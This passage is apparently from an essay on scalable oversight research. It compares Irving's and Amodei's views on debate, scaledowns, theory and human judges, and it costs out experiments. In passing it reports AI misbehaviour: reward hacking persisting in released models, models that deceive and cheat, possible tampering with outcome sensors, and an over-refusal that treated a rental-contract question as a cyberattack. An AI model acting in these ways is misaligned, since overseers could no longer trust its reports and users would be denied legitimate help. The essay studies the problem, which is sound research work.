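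Irving illustrates this with Go. A program trained against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work only against that opponent and then loses badly to a stronger one. Irving, once a strong amateur, noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against weak players. By his account, AlphaGo's developers had a version that looked superhuman when it played itself and earlier versions, but a human beat it easily. They adjusted the training and tried again.

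AlphaGo's developers could fix the failure because it produced a weak player, which was easy to notice. An alignment failure might produce a capable system that does serious harm before anyone can retrain it. As an illustration, Irving supposes that each kind of failure happens 20% of the time. A laboratory could lose one model in five to poor performance and keep improving. But if a single alignment failure ended the process, the chance of getting through five generations would be 33%.

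This argument is strongest if alignment failures stay hidden until they are irreversible. People have noticed many failures before that point, including the cheating that Amodei describes. But Irving counts such cases as bad news. Laboratories have tried hard to remove reward hacking and still find it in the models they release.

### The dispute over generalization

Irving says that he and Amodei disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behavior would keep behaving well as it was scaled up. Irving thought that no data from below human level could settle what would happen above it.

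That is Irving's recollection, but Amodei has since defended a more cautious version of the same view. In the 2026 essay, Amodei writes that training a model's character "generalizes well," but that nobody can know this for sure. Amodei also expects hidden flaws in training to be especially likely to appear when systems become more powerful than people. The two therefore agree about when the danger is greatest but disagree about how reassuring good behavior is before then.

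Irving's doubts come partly from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot he worked on around 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that stronger models may generalize better, but says that Claude Fable recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. This is weaker evidence than the poems, since such a refusal could come from a separate safety filter.

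Amodei offers interpretability research as another answer to the problem of extrapolation. Researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing, which could in principle show how it would behave in situations that nobody can stage. In the podcast interview, Amodei compared interpretability to an X-ray and warned against training models to look good on it, because it would then stop being an independent test. He also said that it was nowhere near ready for this use. He reports much progress since then, but still describes predicting untested behavior as possible in principle.

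In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models a "gold mine of insight." This comparison is awkward for the argument Amodei made in 2023, because the models likened to bacteria were the frontier models at the time. Superhuman systems might make today's models look just as uninformative. But today's models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers can at least study those behaviors directly.

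Both men have a stake in the answer, because Amodei's company builds frontier models and Irving cofounded Resolution, a research organization that is relying heavily on theory.

### Building an experiment around an obstacle

A scaledown differs from an ordinary toy problem in that the experimenters choose to preserve an expected obstacle. The pixel game preserved the knowledge gap between debaters and judge, but its debaters could search for the best reply, so it could not reproduce an argument whose flaw neither side can find. The reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues are closer to what Irving wants because they included an expected obstacle, an imperfect judge under heavy optimization.

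A scaled-down experiment on obfuscated arguments could build on Barnes and Christiano's example of a number that is hard to factor. The experimenter multiplies two secret primes, gives the debaters the product, and allows only arguments about where its factors are. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 100 ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor, which is false for exactly one range.

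The honest debater can factor the number and point to the false statement if the number is small, but has to guess if it is too large to factor. Researchers could increase the size of the number until the original rules stop working, and see whether prover-estimator debate still works. They would know the right answer throughout, and could use small models.

Irving hopes for results like this, in which one algorithm overcomes an obstacle and another doesn't. A laboratory could then test the better algorithm on its own systems. But a scaledown can reproduce only an obstacle that somebody has already thought of, and success against it is no evidence about other obstacles.

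### What theory could add

Irving would like to describe a superhuman system mathematically, as a large collection of very good rules of thumb, and prove that some oversight method works on it. He says nobody can do this yet for any method in use. Existing theorems about debate rely on conditions that real systems may not meet, such as stable arguments or debaters who can write out every step.

Such a description might not need much detail about neural networks. Irving, whose doctorate was in computational physics, points out that physicists can predict how a steel beam will behave without modeling its atoms. He also expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments, because computers can check proofs and AI models are best at tasks with checkable results.

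A checked proof shows that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but researchers still have to decide whether those definitions describe a real AI system. Amodei's main criticism applies to this decision. After more than a decade of work on AI systems, he has become skeptical of predictions from first principles because tidy arguments often rest on hidden assumptions that turn out to be false, such as that a model will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal.

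Theory may be more useful for ruling methods out. If a method fails in a simple mathematical model that makes generous assumptions, its supporters have to explain why it would do better in reality. Irving wants alignment researchers to value such results the way complexity theorists do. Some of the best-known theorems in complexity theory show that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP.

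### Debates that fall apart after a few turns

Irving says current models can sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, while people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. He gives no figures for the decay. His claim fits the repeated finding that rebuttals add little, although the debates behind that finding were short. The limit may also reflect how little companies train models to debate.

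If he is right, current models can't fairly test methods that need many rounds. Errors compound over many exchanges, as they do over the steps of any long task. If each exchange independently has a 95% chance of keeping the debate on track, a debate of 100 exchanges will almost certainly fail, but at 99.9% it will succeed about 90% of the time. A long debate that fails today may therefore show only that the debaters are unreliable, and long debates could become practical suddenly.

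Researchers could separate the two by testing one exchange at a time. They could give the models a correct transcript of the first 40 exchanges, ask for the next one, and check whether it moves the dispute toward the error. This would measure the debaters' reliability without waiting for models that can complete the whole debate. It would not show what happens when training rewards a debater for steering all 100 exchanges, so people and simulated agents remain useful for studying long-range strategy.

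### What is scarce now

In 2018, researchers lacked models that could argue. When Cotra wrote in 2021, suitable models existed, but only a few organizations offered jobs working on them. Capable models are now widely available, but trustworthy verdicts are scarce on questions where the model is better than the person checking it.

Sandwiching relies on experts to judge the results, so it stops working when a model becomes more capable than they are. Cotra suggested giving both experts and non-experts the best available AI assistance. If models trained by the two groups behaved alike, the oversight method would no longer depend on the overseers' expertise. But both groups could be wrong in the same way, especially if they used the same assistant.

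Cotra's other suggestion was to wait until the answer is known. Researchers could train one stock-picking model on the judgments of assisted analysts and another on how prices moved over the following year, then compare them. This works for forecasts, but it is slow, and many important questions never get a clear answer. She also warned that very capable systems might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes.

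Irving complains that he can't find a public chart showing how quickly models are improving at tasks without checkable answers. Without one, it is hard to say how large the capability gap is on the questions debate is meant for.

### Mathematics as a real capability gap

Mathematics avoids part of this problem. The best models are now better at it than nearly all the people who might oversee them, so researchers no longer have to create a gap between model and judge by hiding a story from the judge or using a weaker one. A proof checker can also confirm results that no available judge could have verified alone.

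The training experiments on mathematics used weaker models as judges, so they have not yet used this gap with people. A more direct test would take statements that a model has recently proved or disproved in a form a computer can check. Two copies of the model would debate each statement in ordinary language, and people with, say, an undergraduate degree in mathematics would judge the debate. The judges would see the formal proof only after giving their verdicts.

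The debaters' training would also have to exclude the checker. Cotra considered Go a poor test of alignment, even though programs play it far better than people, because wins and losses already provide a precise training signal. Formal mathematics has the same drawback, since nobody needs debate to train a model whose proofs a computer can check. The experiment is therefore informative only if the method has to work without that signal.

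Even a good result in mathematics might not carry over to other subjects. Mathematical debates would be a hard test for methods that need stable arguments, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. They would also reveal little about how judges handle conflicting evidence. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the question in ordinary language.

### What each kind of work costs

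The table compares what researchers can do with different levels of access.

| Access | What it allows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A few processors, owned or rented | Simulations, image games and training open models. Jones trained about 200 Hex models in 500 hours on consumer graphics cards, and Wells and colleagues paid about $250 per debate training run. | The models are weaker than the best ones. |
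| Paid access to commercial models | Debates between strong models. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 model judgments. | Outsiders often can't retrain the models. Engels and colleagues had this problem with their adversaries. |
| A place inside a laboratory | Training and inspecting the strongest models, including unreleased ones | Leading models already cost roughly $100 million each to train in 2023, and few people have access. |

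Proofs need little equipment, although Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help find them. Experiments with human judges need people's time, whatever model is involved.

Small experiments are cheap to repeat, but researchers can easily fail to take advantage of this. The main results of Wells and colleagues come from a single random seed, and ten seeds would have cost about $2,500 at their prices. Trying 256 settings, the number Lourie and colleagues needed for an accurate scaling law, would cost about $64,000. That is expensive for a small group but far cheaper than training a frontier model.

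Outside researchers may soon see more of what happens inside laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Their job is to check safety practices and help assess models and training, which is different from being given a frontier model on which to test debate.

Cotra argued an extra researcher is often most useful in a field that already has a few people but is not yet crowded. In 2021 she thought work on aligning strong models was at that stage. Irving says all the large laboratories now use some form of scalable oversight but do hardly any theory. If so, an independent group can probably contribute more with a proof, a carefully designed scaledown or a well-replicated training experiment than with another short debate between commercial models. People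 inside the laboratories are best placed to test whether those results hold in a full training run.
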